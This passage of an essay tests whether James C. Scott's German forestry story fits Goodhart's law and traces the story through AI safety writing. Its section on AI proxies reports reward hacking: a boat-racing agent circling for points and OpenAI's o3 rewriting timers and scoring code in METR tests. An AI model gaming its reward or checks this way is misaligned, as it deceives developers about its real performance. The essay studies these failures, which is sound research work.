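Manheim had already written about legibility in March, in Ribbonfarm's *Go Corporate or Go Home* (2016), where he asked why start-ups turn into bureaucracies as they grow. In a tiny company, the founders can keep everyone's work in their heads. Once managers no longer know all the employees, they need records of who reports to whom and what each division earns, and they can keep such records only if the company's structure is fairly simple. Manheim concluded that to grow, a company has to give up some flexibility for legibility.

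He warned that maps which "dictate the territory" lead to the "Authoritarian High-Modernist Recipe for Failure," although he thought imposing structure was probably a good idea in a business. The "Recipe for Failure" phrase is a heading in Rao's *A Big Little Idea Called Legibility*, so the unattributed "recipe for failure" in Manheim's June essay almost certainly came from Rao too.

In his March essay, Manheim uses "tree" in the mathematical sense, for a branching network in which each employee has one manager. He compares a company's chain of command to trees that bear reliable crops if managers keep them pruned, and its informal working arrangements to a thicket of vines, bushes and weeds "where the real work gets done." He seems to have arrived at this image, which resembles Scott's planted and unplanted forests, by extending the pun on "tree."

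In his June essay on Ribbonfarm, Manheim wrote that the world seems to have improved overall wherever metrics spread. He thought Rao's recipe didn't explain in enough detail how imposed legibility leads to Goodhart's law, so he suggested three mechanisms in its place.

A metric leaves out dimensions of what it measures. To describe how n people share g kinds of goods, you need (n − 1) × g numbers, because the last person gets whatever is left. For three people and four kinds of goods, that is eight numbers. Economists often reduce these numbers to a single figure for social welfare, which lets them calculate the best distribution, but it is hard to say what the figure represents.

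Metrics also leave out causes. In Manheim's example, a good grade in a first university statistics course predicts a good grade in the second because students need the earlier material. A department can predict grades without knowing the reason, but it can't raise grades in the second course by marking the first more generously, because the students won't have learned any more.

Finally, people forget that a metric stands for something else. Investors look at bond ratings to judge how likely a borrower is to default. Once regulators use the ratings to decide how much capital a bank must hold, the ratings matter in themselves, whether or not they still reflect the risk. Manheim calls this reification, or treating an abstraction as a real thing.

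His account applies quite well to the foresters' tables, which counted only a wood's timber and left out what made it grow. But the foresters did something odder than reification. They planted forests whose trees resembled the standard tree in their tables, rather than mistaking that standard tree for a real one.

In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) later thanked Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, another AI alignment researcher, for prompting his initial interest in Goodhart's law, and Rao for letting him explore the ideas in guest posts. So Manheim's interest in Goodhart's law came from people working on AI, and he then connected it with legibility in his posts on Rao's blog. This is the reverse of what one would expect if the forestry story had taught AI researchers to distrust proxies.

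The 2020 paper cites one of Manheim's own Ribbonfarm essays but, like his 2018 paper with Garrabrant, nothing by James C. Scott. The citations therefore provide good evidence for a link only up to June 2016.

Manheim kept recommending the essays. When a reader in a LessWrong discussion wondered whether businesses had learned anything useful about bad measures, he pointed the reader to the March essay and to Ribbonfarm's *Overpowered Metrics Eat Underspecified Goals*, which begins from the observation that most organizations have only a rough idea of what they want. The two essays discuss legibility and vague goals, but not the spruce forests.

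Other people connected the forestry story to Goodhart's law, including one of Alexander's commenters and the start-up blogger of July 2017. Neither needed Manheim for this, since anyone who had read James C. Scott and knew Goodhart's law could have made the connection alone.

### What did the foresters want?

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a proxy and the optimizer's intended goal. Calling the forestry story an example requires saying what the foresters intended and what they measured instead.

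Timber, the obvious candidate for the proxy, was also what the foresters wanted. The blog post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* points out that Goodhart's law is about intermediate measures. A health officer who counts smallpox cases is counting what they want to reduce, and any inaccuracy in the count is a different problem. A forester who measures timber to sell it is in much the same position.

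The smallpox example also counts against the strongest claim in Manheim's June essay, that simplified metrics always ignore causes and so inevitably create bad incentives. The number of smallpox cases is about as simple as a metric can be. Officials might hide cases to look good, but if they lower the number by vaccinating people, they have done what everyone wanted.

The forest also departs from Goodhart's law because the foresters' measure got better once they made it a target, whereas the law implies it should have got worse. In a mixed wood, a table for a standard tree gave only a rough idea of what was standing there. After foresters planted large tracts with trees of the same species and age, the tables described the real trees quite closely. Scott writes in *Seeing Like a State* that harvesting logs of similar size let the foresters forecast yields successfully.

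The law fits better if the goal was the one the foresters stated, a constant supply of wood. Nobody can measure wood that will grow a century from now, so the growth of the present crop has to serve as a proxy. In his 2020 paper, Manheim lists this among the ways metrics fail: when outcomes come too late to measure, people rely on earlier ones without knowing how those relate to the goal. Foresters had an extreme form of this problem because their rotation was eighty years.

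Chief foresters' demand that guards keep their sections tidy is a clearer example of Goodhart's law. A tidy section may at first have been a fair sign of a conscientious guard. But once inspectors looked for tidiness, guards had a reason to have every fallen branch removed, including dead wood that would have fed the soil.

In this case, people respond to a measure, and what it was supposed to indicate gets worse. The case also involves the removal of organic matter, which is better supported than monoculture as a cause of falling yields. However, Scott gives no evidence that guards cleared more wood than their superiors wanted. The foresters also had practical reasons to clear the ground, since this made the trees easier to reach and fell.

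### The four kinds

Garrabrant's four kinds of Goodhart effect allow a more exact test. In the 2018 version, a regulator chooses among the possible states of a system. Each state s has a true value G(s), which the regulator doesn't fully know, and a measured value M(s). The regulator accepts only states where M(s) reaches a threshold c. For a forest, the states could be different ways of stocking a piece of land, M could be the growth of the present crop, and G could be the wood the land will supply over several centuries.

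The regressional kind requires only random error. In the simplest model, M = G + error, so anyone who picks the state with the highest M is partly selecting for error in its favor. Suppose the errors are as large as the true differences between stands and independent of them, and both follow a bell curve. Then a stand that measures 40 percent above average will typically be only 20 percent above it. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this is unavoidable with any inexact measure.

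Regression to the mean could make a healthy forest seem to decline. If foresters remembered the most impressive stands of the first generation, some of which had unusually good weather, the next crop on the same ground would probably disappoint them. Plochmann named no plots when he reported that second-generation spruce grew worse, so regression could account for part of his figure. But he was describing soil that had become compacted and acidic, which random error can't cause.

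In the extremal kind, the regulator pushes the system into conditions where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its designers planned for, so a given reading corresponds to more damage than it used to. In their model, the goal G equals M + x when the proxy M is at or below a limit a, and M + y when M is above it.

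This fits the forests fairly well. In a mixed wood, a stand that was growing well would probably keep growing well, because the leaf litter renewed the soil. Foresters who wanted more timber moved to pure spruce, where good growth was a less reliable sign of future growth. But the wind gauge fails only at high readings, whereas even a slow-growing stand of pure spruce would drop needles that make poor humus. The trouble comes from the choice of species rather than from an extreme yield.

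The story most closely matches the causal kind, in which the regulator's own action breaks the relationship between the measure and the goal. For example, someone might use accurate wind speed measurements to choose a site for windmills, then build so many that they slow the wind. This can happen even if the builder understands the measurements perfectly.

Good soil helps both the current crop of trees and the next one, so strong growth now is usually a good sign for the future. Planting spruce increased growth without improving the soil and, if Plochmann was right, used up what the old forest had left there. The planting therefore misled any forester who judged the land's prospects by the excellent first crop.

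In Manheim and Garrabrant's example of manipulating a metric, a teacher changes students' grades without improving their learning. The foresters, however, had real wood to sell. Forestry as an example of causal Goodhart also depends on a later decline in growth, which is well supported only for some sites. Where later crops grew as well as the first, there was no causal Goodhart effect.

The adversarial kind of Goodhart's law requires someone with different goals who responds to how the regulator uses the measure. Trees can't do this, as Scott recognized when he contrasted them with taxpayers, who could flee, evade the tax or revolt. Bark beetles do take advantage of uniform spruce, but they would do the same if nobody had measured the trees.

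The villagers were political actors who interfered with the foresters' plans by grazing animals and taking firewood. But they wanted fodder and fuel, and had no reason to care what the yield tables recorded. In the story, only the forest guards had much reason to improve their results on a measure.

### Windows, bushels and loaves

Scott's book has a much better example of adversarial Goodhart. When France taxed doors and windows, peasants built with fewer openings to reduce their tax.

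Suppose one house has eight openings and another, half its size, has four. The count gives the right ratio of their sizes. If the owner of the larger house bricks up four openings, the count makes the two houses look equal, although their sizes haven't changed. The treasury could make up the lost money by charging more for each opening, but this would give everyone another reason to brick them up.

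Manheim and Garrabrant separate cases like the French window tax from what they call cobra effects, after a story about British officials in India who offered a reward for dead cobras. People supposedly bred cobras to collect it and ended up increasing their number. The British officials were deliberately using a reward to change what people did, while the French officials wanted to estimate the size of houses and accidentally gave people a reason to brick up windows. That makes the tax closer to Campbell's law, in which people corrupt a measure because they know somebody will base decisions on it.

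The window tax and the spruce forests call for different precautions. A peasant could brick up a window in a day or two, and an assessor could notice on the next visit, so officials could watch for gaming and change the tax. The first planters of spruce would have had to live well past a hundred to see how the second crop did, and watching the first crop more closely would not have told them much about the second.

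Scott also describes older tricks, taken from the historian Witold Kula. By custom, French peasants owed their lord a fixed number of bushels of grain, and they would have fiercely resisted any increase. Lords could use a bigger bushel instead. Kula estimated that the bushel used to collect the main feudal rent grew by a third between 1674 and 1716. A lord could also raise rents 25 percent by insisting that peasants heap the grain above the rim instead of leveling it off.

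Bakers had a similar problem, since raising the price of bread could start a riot. When flour became more expensive, they changed the size and weight of the loaf instead. In each case, the number people watched stayed the same while the amount of food changed. These are clear examples of people gaming a measure, and they appear just a few pages after the forestry story. The bushel example would illustrate Goodhart's law better than that story does.

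### The goods nobody counted

The villagers' losses are separate from both gaming and declining yields. The foresters' tables would have left out grazing and wild food even if each crop of spruce had grown better than the last.

In his 2020 paper, Manheim shows how such an omission affects decisions. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's measured results, science, art and physical education don't count. The school will be under pressure to cut art even if nobody there has anything against it. Similarly, a forester judged only on timber had good reason to clear plants that villagers used.

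This is a Goodhart effect only if timber was a proxy for the villagers' welfare, and the crown's officials weren't using it as one. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition refers to the goal the optimizer intends, and these officials didn't intend the forest to feed anyone's cattle. Someone who thinks a forest should benefit everyone living near it can still reasonably call timber a bad proxy for that.

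The blog post *goodhart as epistemologist* describes such cases better. It treats targets as filters that reduce the information managers have to deal with, and Goodhart's law as one way this can go wrong. It describes "teaching to the test" as a failure to test for the outcomes you want. Similarly, the tables worked well as a filter for the crown but removed nearly everything that mattered to a peasant.

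The distinction affects what would help. Manheim suggests measuring the neglected outcomes, even crudely, because a rough measure of something valuable is often much better than none. That could work in a school whose head teacher cares about art. In the forests, it would have helped only if officials had wanted to protect the villagers' uses, and some officials wanted to eliminate them. A survey of who raked leaves, and where, would have helped those officials do so.

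### How much wood did they lose?

The remaining claim is that the plantations eventually failed at producing wood. Scott's figure for the loss compares later spruce only with earlier spruce, so it doesn't show whether the plantations ended up producing less than the old forest. That depends on how far the first crop outgrew the old forest, which Scott doesn't say. Even if the proxy stopped tracking the goal, people may still have been better off than when they started.

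Let the old forest's yield be 1 and the first plantation's yield be r. If the later crop yields a fraction d less than the first, it yields r × (1 − d). It equals the old forest when r = 1 ÷ (1 − d). For a loss of 20 percent, that makes r 1.25, and for a loss of 30 percent it makes r about 1.43. Some invented values for the first crop show how much depends on r:

| First crop (old forest = 1) | Later crop after a 20 percent loss | Later crop after a 30 percent loss |
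|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.43 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| 1.60 | 1.28 | 1.12 |

Scott calls the profits from the first rotation "stunning," which suggests that r was large, but profits can also rise because merchants pay more for uniform logs.

It is also unclear which old forest to compare the spruce plantations with. Many of the old woods were badly worn out, so almost any healthy plantation would have produced more timber. A forester like Karl Gayer, who wanted mixed woods, could fairly object that the proper comparison is with a well-kept mixed forest, which could have produced more than the spruce.

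Plochmann's 20 to 30 percent is the total decline over two or three generations, so subtracting it again at each replanting would exaggerate the loss. Together, the first crop and one later crop exceed two harvests from the old forest if the first crop was 11 to 18 percent larger than an old-forest harvest, depending on the size of the decline. This comparison favors the spruce because it stops after two harvests, and a permanent loss of growth would reduce later harvests too.

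Scott also says that scientific forestry shortened the rotation, so a smaller crop can still mean more wood per year. If a stand yields 10 percent less than before but is ready after 80 years instead of 100, it produces 12.5 percent more wood a year. Comparing one felling with another would not show this increase.

Whether the decline counts as a failure depends on what the planner wanted. If a treasury discounts future income at 3 percent a year, losing 30 percent of the crop felled eighty years after the first is equivalent to losing less than 3 percent of the first crop. An official who thought only about income might well have planted the spruce even after reading Plochmann's booklet, but a forester who had promised the crown a constant volume of wood would have had to object.

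## Where does the story appear in writing about AI safety?

Few writers on AI safety tell the forestry story. Those who cite James C. Scott mostly borrow his terms "legibility" and "high modernism," often for arguments that don't depend on his work. The story is more prominent in writing about the Internet, by people who took it directly from Scott's book. It only partly fits as an analogy for training an AI and can mislead. Experiments on AI models are better evidence about proxies than the spruce plantations are.

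### Papers that cite Scott

*Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) discusses adversarial attacks, which deliberately change an input so that a machine learning system misreads it. For example, a pattern on a pair of glasses can stop a camera from recognizing the wearer. The paper uses Scott to explain why governments like machine learning. It argues that many machine learning systems exist to make decisions at scale, generally without human intervention, and that these systems provide legibility in Scott's sense. It calls software that tags the objects in a photograph a "literal example" because the software makes readable what nobody could see before.

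The paper explains legibility through Scott's examples of land tenure and surnames rather than forests. These suit the subject because people, unlike trees, can hide from a camera. Wearing the patterned glasses is much like a French peasant bricking up a window. The paper's political argument doesn't depend on Scott, though. It relies on an observation by Meredith Whittaker of the research institute AI Now that facial recognition is usually deployed by employers, landlords and the police.

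*Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) borrows the term "legible" for a different purpose. In its summary of Scott, a state can't simply ask everyone what they want because the answers would vary too much, so it develops standard metrics that make some information legible and leave the rest illegible. The paper calls anything "legible" that a computer system can perceive, represent or process. A music streaming service, for example, can't tell whether someone is listening while working or while seeing friends. The paper proposes using large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to make more of this cultural context legible.

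A service that knew when its listeners had company could choose better songs for them, but it could also sell that information, and Scott might have asked who would be reading it. The paper's definition concerns what a system can represent, and it does not depend on Scott's writing about tax collectors or foresters.

Scott matters more to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which classifies ways for groups of people to govern AI collectively. It uses his account of how central schemes fail when they suppress metis to explain why state control is insufficient and why many separate decision centers can succeed where a single planner can't. The paper acknowledges that a bare classification would lack this argument, though the categories would still stand without Scott, with less justification. It doesn't use the forest example, which would have been weak here because villagers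 had no metis about pure spruce.

The AI governance paper *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) lists among its references both Scott's book and "Corrigibility," a 2015 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about designing AI systems that accept correction. The paper draws on both literatures, but listing the two works together doesn't connect Scott's ideas to the report's.

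### Texts that only resemble Scott

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, often sounds like Scott without citing him. In *On green* (2024), he uses the five colors of the card game Magic: The Gathering to describe attitudes to life. Green stands for nature, tradition and a readiness to let things be. Carlsmith thinks rationalists and effective altruists often miss whatever wisdom green has, and that some AI safety researchers are trying to formalize it. Researchers working on "soft optimization," for instance, look for a way to build a powerful AI that doesn't push the world to an extreme. In a note, he credits Garrabrant with describing such ideas as green.

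The essay never mentions Scott, and its argument doesn't come from him. Carlsmith imagines somebody casually cutting down an ancient redwood for lumber and feels that the tree deserves a kind of respect that its usefulness to people can't explain. Scott's complaint was that the foresters had misjudged what was useful. Carlsmith also compares AIs that fill the universe with one thing to the monocultures that invasive species create, and he uses "high-modernist" once, to describe a style of science. In an earlier essay in the series, he lists "high-modernism-gone-wrong" next to communism as a case of neglecting messy, concrete things for an abstraction. Scott did most to popularize "high modernism" in this sense, so the phrase probably comes from him indirectly.

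Carlsmith's readers came closer to the forestry story. One named high modernism as a source of catastrophes that happen when people "are not Green enough," such as central planning and China's campaign to exterminate sparrows. Another described people who replace natural crops with a single variety, get blights, and resolve to be less stupid next time, only to find the environment more interconnected than they had thought. This reader suggested that it may then be easier to respect the environment than to keep track of all its connections. A third replied that such failures only show a lack of skill. In forestry, the pine plantations of South Australia support the third reader, because researchers there learned why the second crop had declined, and later crops did better.

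Some LessWrong users now shorten "high modernist" to "HM" and apply it to people who would rather take charge than share power, even when deciding what to do with a friendly AI. At least one reader asked what HM meant.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government through many small steps, as AI takes over the work that institutions need them to do. It quotes AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's 2019 warning that machine learning will make us better at getting "what we can measure," which could cause a slow catastrophe. It also calls for research into "ecosystem alignment," which might draw on systems ecology. The story of the spruce plantations could easily illustrate these points.

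The paper doesn't cite James Scott. For some of the subjects he covers, it cites Charles Tilly's history of European states and Margaret Levi's book on how rulers raise revenue. It also cites a 2016 essay by Scott Alexander about an economy of automated corporations, but not his review of James Scott's book, so the paper's likeness to the forestry story is only a resemblance.

Writers who explain Goodhart's law to people interested in AI have plenty of examples besides scientific forestry. LessWrong's entry on the law uses a Soviet shoe factory, and the titles of the posts it lists refer to World of Warcraft, cricket, clickbait and a school that gamed its statistics, but not to forests.

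In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth uses the example of "instagram food," meaning elaborate burgers and milkshakes that photograph beautifully but taste mediocre. He uses it to explain a problem with training an AI on people's ratings of its behavior. If people sometimes rate bad behavior as good, training will favor that behavior too. The burger is a better example of this than spruce because its looks and taste are plainly different things, whereas foresters who measured timber also wanted timber.

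### Scott's readers outside the rationalist community

Henry Farrell, the political scientist who defended Scott against Brad DeLong, wrote more directly about technology in "The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism," an article with the sociologist Marion Fourcade. Farrell and Fourcade (2023) treat legibility primarily as a matter of classification. Bureaucracies turned rich, ambiguous relationships into thin information that they could use, and then reorganized society to match their categories. The article's examples include compulsory surnames and the rebuilding of Paris. Farrell and Fourcade add that markets also standardized things, and they compare both bureaucracies and markets with the way machine learning sorts people.

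When Scott died, Farrell (2024) returned to the subject in *High Modernism made our world*, likening the planners of the 1960s to Silicon Valley entrepreneurs who believed that "algorithms and objective functions" would make the world more efficient and harmonious. An objective function is the quantity that a program tries to maximize, so this comes close to the worry about proxies in AI alignment. Farrell sees a resemblance to Soviet planning in a Facebook executive's memo that declared, "We connect people. Period."

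The essay also lists other people's uses of Scott, including a series of fantasy novels by Max Gladstone. Of these, "Rewilding the Internet," by Robin Berjon and Farrell's sister Maria Farrell, relies most on the forests. They complain that Internet infrastructure has become concentrated and fragile. They compare the big social media platforms to plantations and want engineers and regulators to restore the Internet as ecologists restore a damaged landscape.

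That argument depends on the forestry story's claim that uniform stands are vulnerable to storms and insects, which is better supported than its claim that the second crop declined. The comparison would hold even if every later generation of spruce had grown well. But it can't show that the Internet is fragile, which would take evidence about networks and the companies that run them.

Farrell also recommends *Seeing Like a Data Structure* (2024), an essay by Barath Raghavan and the security specialist Bruce Schneier. A data structure is a way of organizing information in a program. Raghavan and Schneier describe how officials reduced societies and ecosystems to simple pictures, then used those pictures to impose new arrangements from above. They write that computing uses "the same tricks," but faster and nearly everywhere.

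In *The slovenly wilderness*, the critic Rob Horning applies Scott's ideas to the AI industry. He describes AI hype as mainly about eliminating local knowledge, by companies that want to shape people to fit their techniques of observation. But he also expects people to develop new local knowledge that makes AI systems seem to work. An office worker who has learned which of a chatbot's answers to check has this kind of knowledge. Horning's prediction follows Scott's point about work-to-rule strikes, that formal systems depend on skills nobody wrote down. If Horning is right, a company that replaces its experienced staff with AI may lose the people who were making the AI useful.

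None of these arguments depends on Rao or Alexander. Farrell was writing about Scott's book before Rao's essay appeared, and the 2024 essay mentions neither Rao nor Alexander. Scott's ideas therefore reached writing about AI by at least two routes, and writers outside the rationalist community kept more of Scott's interest in power.

### Foresters and developers

Spelled out, the analogy between scientific forestry and AI training looks like this:

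| Forestry story | AI training |
|---|---|
| The forester | The developer |
| The yield table | The reward, a score that training tries to increase |
| The forest | The world in which the AI acts |
| Goods without a price, such as grazing and healthy soil | Values that the developer didn't state |

The last row fits best. Like a forester judged only on timber, an AI rewarded only for finishing a task has no reason to spare anything else. Even here, the motives differ. Some officials wanted to end the villagers' grazing, whereas most AI developers would protect the values they left out if they could think of them all and write them down.

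The other rows match less closely. The forester both chose the measure and planted the trees, so nobody in the story pursued that measure in ways the forester would have rejected. In AI training, the developer chooses the reward, but the resulting model may earn it in ways the developer never intended. The closest parallel to the model in Scott's account is the forest guard who had to keep a tidy section, and Scott gives the guards only a sentence or two.

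The yield table also described the forest and became more accurate as the forest changed to match it. A reward is a target, and the usual worry is that it becomes less accurate as the AI gets better at pursuing it.

The forest could stand for the AI itself, since training changes the AI but doesn't change the world until somebody uses the AI. The goods without a price would then be qualities such as honesty, which training might weaken if the reward didn't measure them. This version is closer to what developers do, because they keep altering the model until it scores well, as foresters kept altering the woods until they yielded more timber. But unlike a forester who has cleared a mixed wood, a developer can go back to a saved copy.

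Alexander's review on Slate Star Codex describes Norway spruce as the tree with the highest yield of lumber per unit of time, which makes the foresters sound like a program maximizing a single number. In *Seeing Like a State*, however, the foresters also wanted a steady income and woods that were easy to manage, and they never had full control of the land.

The analogy is weakest for the most extreme fears about AI. Carlsmith explains the argument for these fears in the earlier of his two essays. Suppose an AI's goal is slightly wrong. An AI with ordinary powers chooses among familiar options, where its goal mostly agrees with the right one. A vastly powerful AI can search a much larger range of options, where the two goals may differ so much that the outcome it rates highest is worth no more to people than a random one.

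Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is airtight. He points out that it would seem to count against humans too, because people whose values agree about everyday cases can disagree wildly about extreme ones. German forestry can't help settle the matter, because the foresters had limited powers and most of what they did to the woods was fairly ordinary farming.

### What AI models do with a proxy

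Researchers can run an AI model many times and examine what it did, so they can test claims about proxies that remain uncertain in the case of the forests. In a well-known early example, OpenAI trained an AI to play the boat-racing game Coast Runners, using the game's score as the reward. The AI learned to steer in a circle and collect the same three power-ups over and over. It got a high score this way, even though it crashed, caught fire and never finished the race.

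Later models do similar things in more useful work. *Reward Hacking*, a reference page, summarizes a June 2025 evaluation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gave tasks to OpenAI's o3 model and found that in between 1 and 2 percent of attempts, it exploited the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. Its methods included rewriting timers and changing the code that calculated the score.

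How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. On one task from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, it eventually cheated in every run. A model that can edit the timer on a speed test can get an excellent result without making its program any faster, and training that rewards the result will encourage it to edit the timer again.

These results confirm the general worry about proxies, but they don't closely resemble the forestry story. The German plantations did produce a lot of wood, whereas o3's cheating was like a forester altering the accounts and leaving the forest alone. METR could also find the cheating by examining what the model had done, while the foresters had to wait for another crop of trees to see the problem.

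An earlier experiment looks more like the forestry story, because the results improved before they got worse. In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied AI models that learn to predict which answers people will prefer. They used one large model in place of human judgment and trained other models, the proxies, to imitate it. They then selected or trained for answers that a proxy rated highly, and checked how the large model rated those answers.

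At first both ratings rose. With enough optimization, the proxy's rating kept rising while the large model's rating fell. In the simpler of their two methods, which generates many answers and keeps the one the proxy likes best, this formula described the true rating well:

R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

Here R is the improvement in the true rating, d measures how far the optimization has moved the answers from where they started, and α and β are numbers fitted to the data. R is greatest at d = α ÷ (2β) and falls to zero at d = α ÷ β. With the invented values α = 4 and β = 1, R peaks at 4 when d = 2, returns to zero at d = 4, and is negative after that.

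So a developer who stops early keeps a real benefit even with a flawed proxy, which is a useful correction to retellings of the forestry story in which everything fails. But the decline in the experiment came from optimizing the proxy harder, so stopping early there means applying less optimization. In Scott's account, the second crop of spruce would have been worse even if the foresters had planted exactly as before, because the first had used up the soil. They would have had to change the trees before there was any sign of trouble.

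*Reward Hacking* also describes research presented at a 2024 machine learning conference, in which researchers explained mathematically why Goodhart's law arises in reinforcement learning, the method of training an AI by reward. They found that the effect is likely in a wide range of environments. Someone who wants to argue that AI systems exploit flawed rewards can therefore cite direct evidence instead of the forestry story.

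### Two meanings of legibility

People who write about AI use "legibility" in two easily confused senses. In Scott's sense, which is the danger in the forestry story, somebody in power simplifies the world in order to manage it. In AI safety, people often want the AI itself to be legible, meaning that they can follow its reasoning and check its work.

*Gradual Disempowerment* has an example of the second. It suggests requiring AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable, so that people can still navigate law, science and public institutions without depending on machines. Unlike Scott's officials, who wanted to read a population weaker than themselves, people here want to read something that may become more powerful than they are.

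People can still confuse the two in practice, because anyone who wants readable AI has to decide how to measure readability. The same paper proposes tracking the complexity of legislation as a proxy for whether humans can understand it. That seems sensible as an indicator, but if a government made it a target, legislators could improve the measure by passing short, simple laws and leaving all the difficult parts to regulations that an AI drafts, and people would understand less.

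Wentworth's point about human ratings raises a similar problem for an AI that explains itself. If developers reward explanations that people find clear and convincing, training will favor such explanations, including false ones. The AI would then only look easy to understand, whereas the foresters did make their woods easier to count.

Language models might also change the first kind of legibility. Scott's officials needed crude categories because they couldn't read a long account of every village. A language model can process millions of such accounts, so *Meaning Is Not A Metric* suggests that these models could help preserve context that ordinary metrics discard. Farrell considers it an open question whether machine learning can capture some of the tacit knowledge Scott valued. He writes that a language model simplifies the text it learned from, but is neither metis nor what Scott called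 *techne*, knowledge that people can state as exact rules.

Better information wouldn't remove Scott's political objection, because a government that understood its villagers perfectly could tax and conscript them more easily. The government would also need to understand the AI, and Farrell calls these models "powerful but incomprehensible." An official who relied on one to describe the country might get answers it had learned would please officials. The official would have no good way to tell, whereas the French assessor who counted windows could go back and count them again.

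## Does the story justify a general distrust of planning?

Many readers go beyond the lesson about proxies and conclude from the German foresters that local knowledge is good and central planning is bad. One forest can't establish that, and this one is a poor example because the plantations paid well for about eighty years and there is good evidence of a later decline only for some sites. The broader lesson therefore depends on the other cases in Scott's book, whose subtitle is *How Certain Schemes to Improve the Human Condition Have Failed*.

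### Choosing the failures

As the subtitle indicates, Scott chose schemes that had failed. Suppose governments carried out 1,000 large schemes in a century. An author could write the same book about ten disasters whether 50 of the schemes had ended in disaster or 900. To find out whether planning makes disaster more likely, you would also have to count the plans that worked and the times things went badly when nobody planned.

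A collection of failures can still show how schemes go wrong. The blog post *Scott's social imagination* (2010) praises the "texture and grain" of Scott's argument. This detail is a strength because readers can follow what the planners in each case didn't know and what happened as a result. But the post also calls the disasters "predictable" and counts scientific forestry among them. Detail can't show that the disasters were predictable, because predicting them requires some idea of how often such schemes fail.

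Scott's own claim is narrower. He thought a full-scale disaster required four conditions together, including an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist it. Testing this would require looking for schemes that met all four conditions and turned out well, which Scott had little reason to include in a book about failure. The objection therefore weakens his thesis somewhat, but it weakens Rao's recipe much more, because the recipe treats failure as simply the last step.

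### The professors' vineyard

The economist Paul Seabright saw the problem early, in a 1999 review of *Seeing Like a State* for the *London Review of Books*. The review opens with a vineyard in the Languedoc, in southern France. Aimé and Véronique Guibert, a wealthy couple who had never made wine, bought it in the early 1970s and consulted two professors, the wine scientist Émile Peynaud and the geologist Henri Enjalbert. The professors thought the site had an ideal microclimate, and that with the right vines, modern methods and fanatical care, its wine could match the best of Bordeaux. This contradicted the received wisdom that great wine came from a tradition nobody could explain or transplant.

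The Guiberts took the advice, and it worked. A French guide compared their first vintage, in 1978, to Château Lafite, and by the time of the review the 1986 vintage was selling for £65 a bottle. Seabright found that nobody who heard the start of this story expected it to end well. He concluded that people have a strong bias against stories in which textbook knowledge succeeds, although they forget this bias when their children fall ill or they board a plane.

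The vineyard is also a selected case, and it doesn't show that professors are usually right. But later retellings of the forestry story fit Seabright's suspicion rather well. Both Rao and Alexander left out the first crop of spruce, when the textbook methods succeeded.

Seabright's main complaint is that Scott tells two stories as if they were one. In the first, officials assume that whatever looks neat must also work. Seabright finds this story compelling, and quotes a case from Ethiopia in which a farmer had to move a large, well-built house some twenty feet to line it up with the others in its row. In the second, every systematic plan based on simplification is bound to fail. This could be a truism, that plans deliver less than their keenest supporters hope, or it could mean that the world would have been better off without such plans.

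Scott never quite asserts the stronger version, as Seabright admits, and he expressly denies in the book that he is making a blanket case against planning. Seabright argues that Scott implies it anyway by going from Soviet collective farms to modern scientific agriculture as if both had failed in the same way. Seabright compares this to saying that Stalin and Delia Smith, a British cookery writer, have both had trouble with eggs. This is a fair criticism of how Scott arranged the book, but not of his stated thesis.

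In 2010 Scott tried to rule out the sweeping reading, writing in Cato Unbound that he was "not a defender of local knowledge and practice across the board," because local practices often include forms of oppression. His essay also gives a case in which an official name could save a life. People in at least five Connecticut towns call their own road to Durham the "Durham Road." This works well for them, but someone bleeding after a crash on the road from Guilford needs to be able to tell the ambulance dispatcher "Route 77."

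Seabright calls Scott "infuriatingly" coy about whether Germany would have been better off without scientific forestry. This criticism is fair, because Scott never gives the old forest's yield. Seabright is less careful in his own summary, where he writes that the foresters uprooted "great forests."

Seabright also thinks Scott exaggerates the value of metis in medicine. Scott's examples include variolation, the traditional practice of deliberately giving people a mild case of smallpox to protect them from a severe one. Seabright replies that traditional medicine also bled patients with leeches, and that folk wisdom in many poor countries approved of cutting umbilical cords with dirty, rusting sickles. On the eve of the Second World War, infant mortality in Italy was as high as it was in Uganda when Seabright wrote. He credits almost all of the modern decline in infant mortality to hygiene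 and public health, which replaced folk wisdom. He suspects that Scott favored metis partly because it makes a better story, which would be the same aesthetic vice Scott found in the planners.

### Farmers who would rather have a salary

Someone reposted the opening of Seabright's review on LessWrong after having too many shallow conversations in which people cited Scott's book against any kind of top-down design. Some of the discussion there defended the popular version as a corrective, on the grounds that planners had once ignored metis so thoroughly that a crude slogan in its favor did some good, even though nobody should want to give up modern crop yields.

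A corrective can mislead people once the original error has gone. Someone who has never encountered high modernism, and learns only that local knowledge is good and planning is bad, has no excessive faith in planning to correct. Scott's own version is less likely to mislead because he explains why states need legibility.

Other LessWrong users have said the book leaves out the benefits of scientific agriculture, which feeds most of the roughly eight billion people alive. The Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops and fertilizer in the second half of the twentieth century, saved millions from starvation. They argue that if high modernism gets the blame for the Soviet famine, it should also get credit for these gains. Scott occasionally acknowledges higher yields, but he does little to help readers weigh them against the failures.

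Some users replied that the Green Revolution wasn't central planning, since the Mexican and Indian governments didn't force the new crops on anyone and the Indian government resisted them for years. If they are right, the Green Revolution is poor evidence for central planning but still good evidence for textbook science, because the new wheat came from plant breeders and not from village tradition. The popular lesson treats planning and science as the same thing, although farmers can choose a laboratory's seed without being forced to, and governments can impose ideas that nobody has tested.

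Another reply was that schemes tend to succeed when people scale up something that has already worked, and fail when they scale up something they only expect to work. This is sensible advice, but the German foresters could have claimed to follow it, since their first crop of spruce had done so well.

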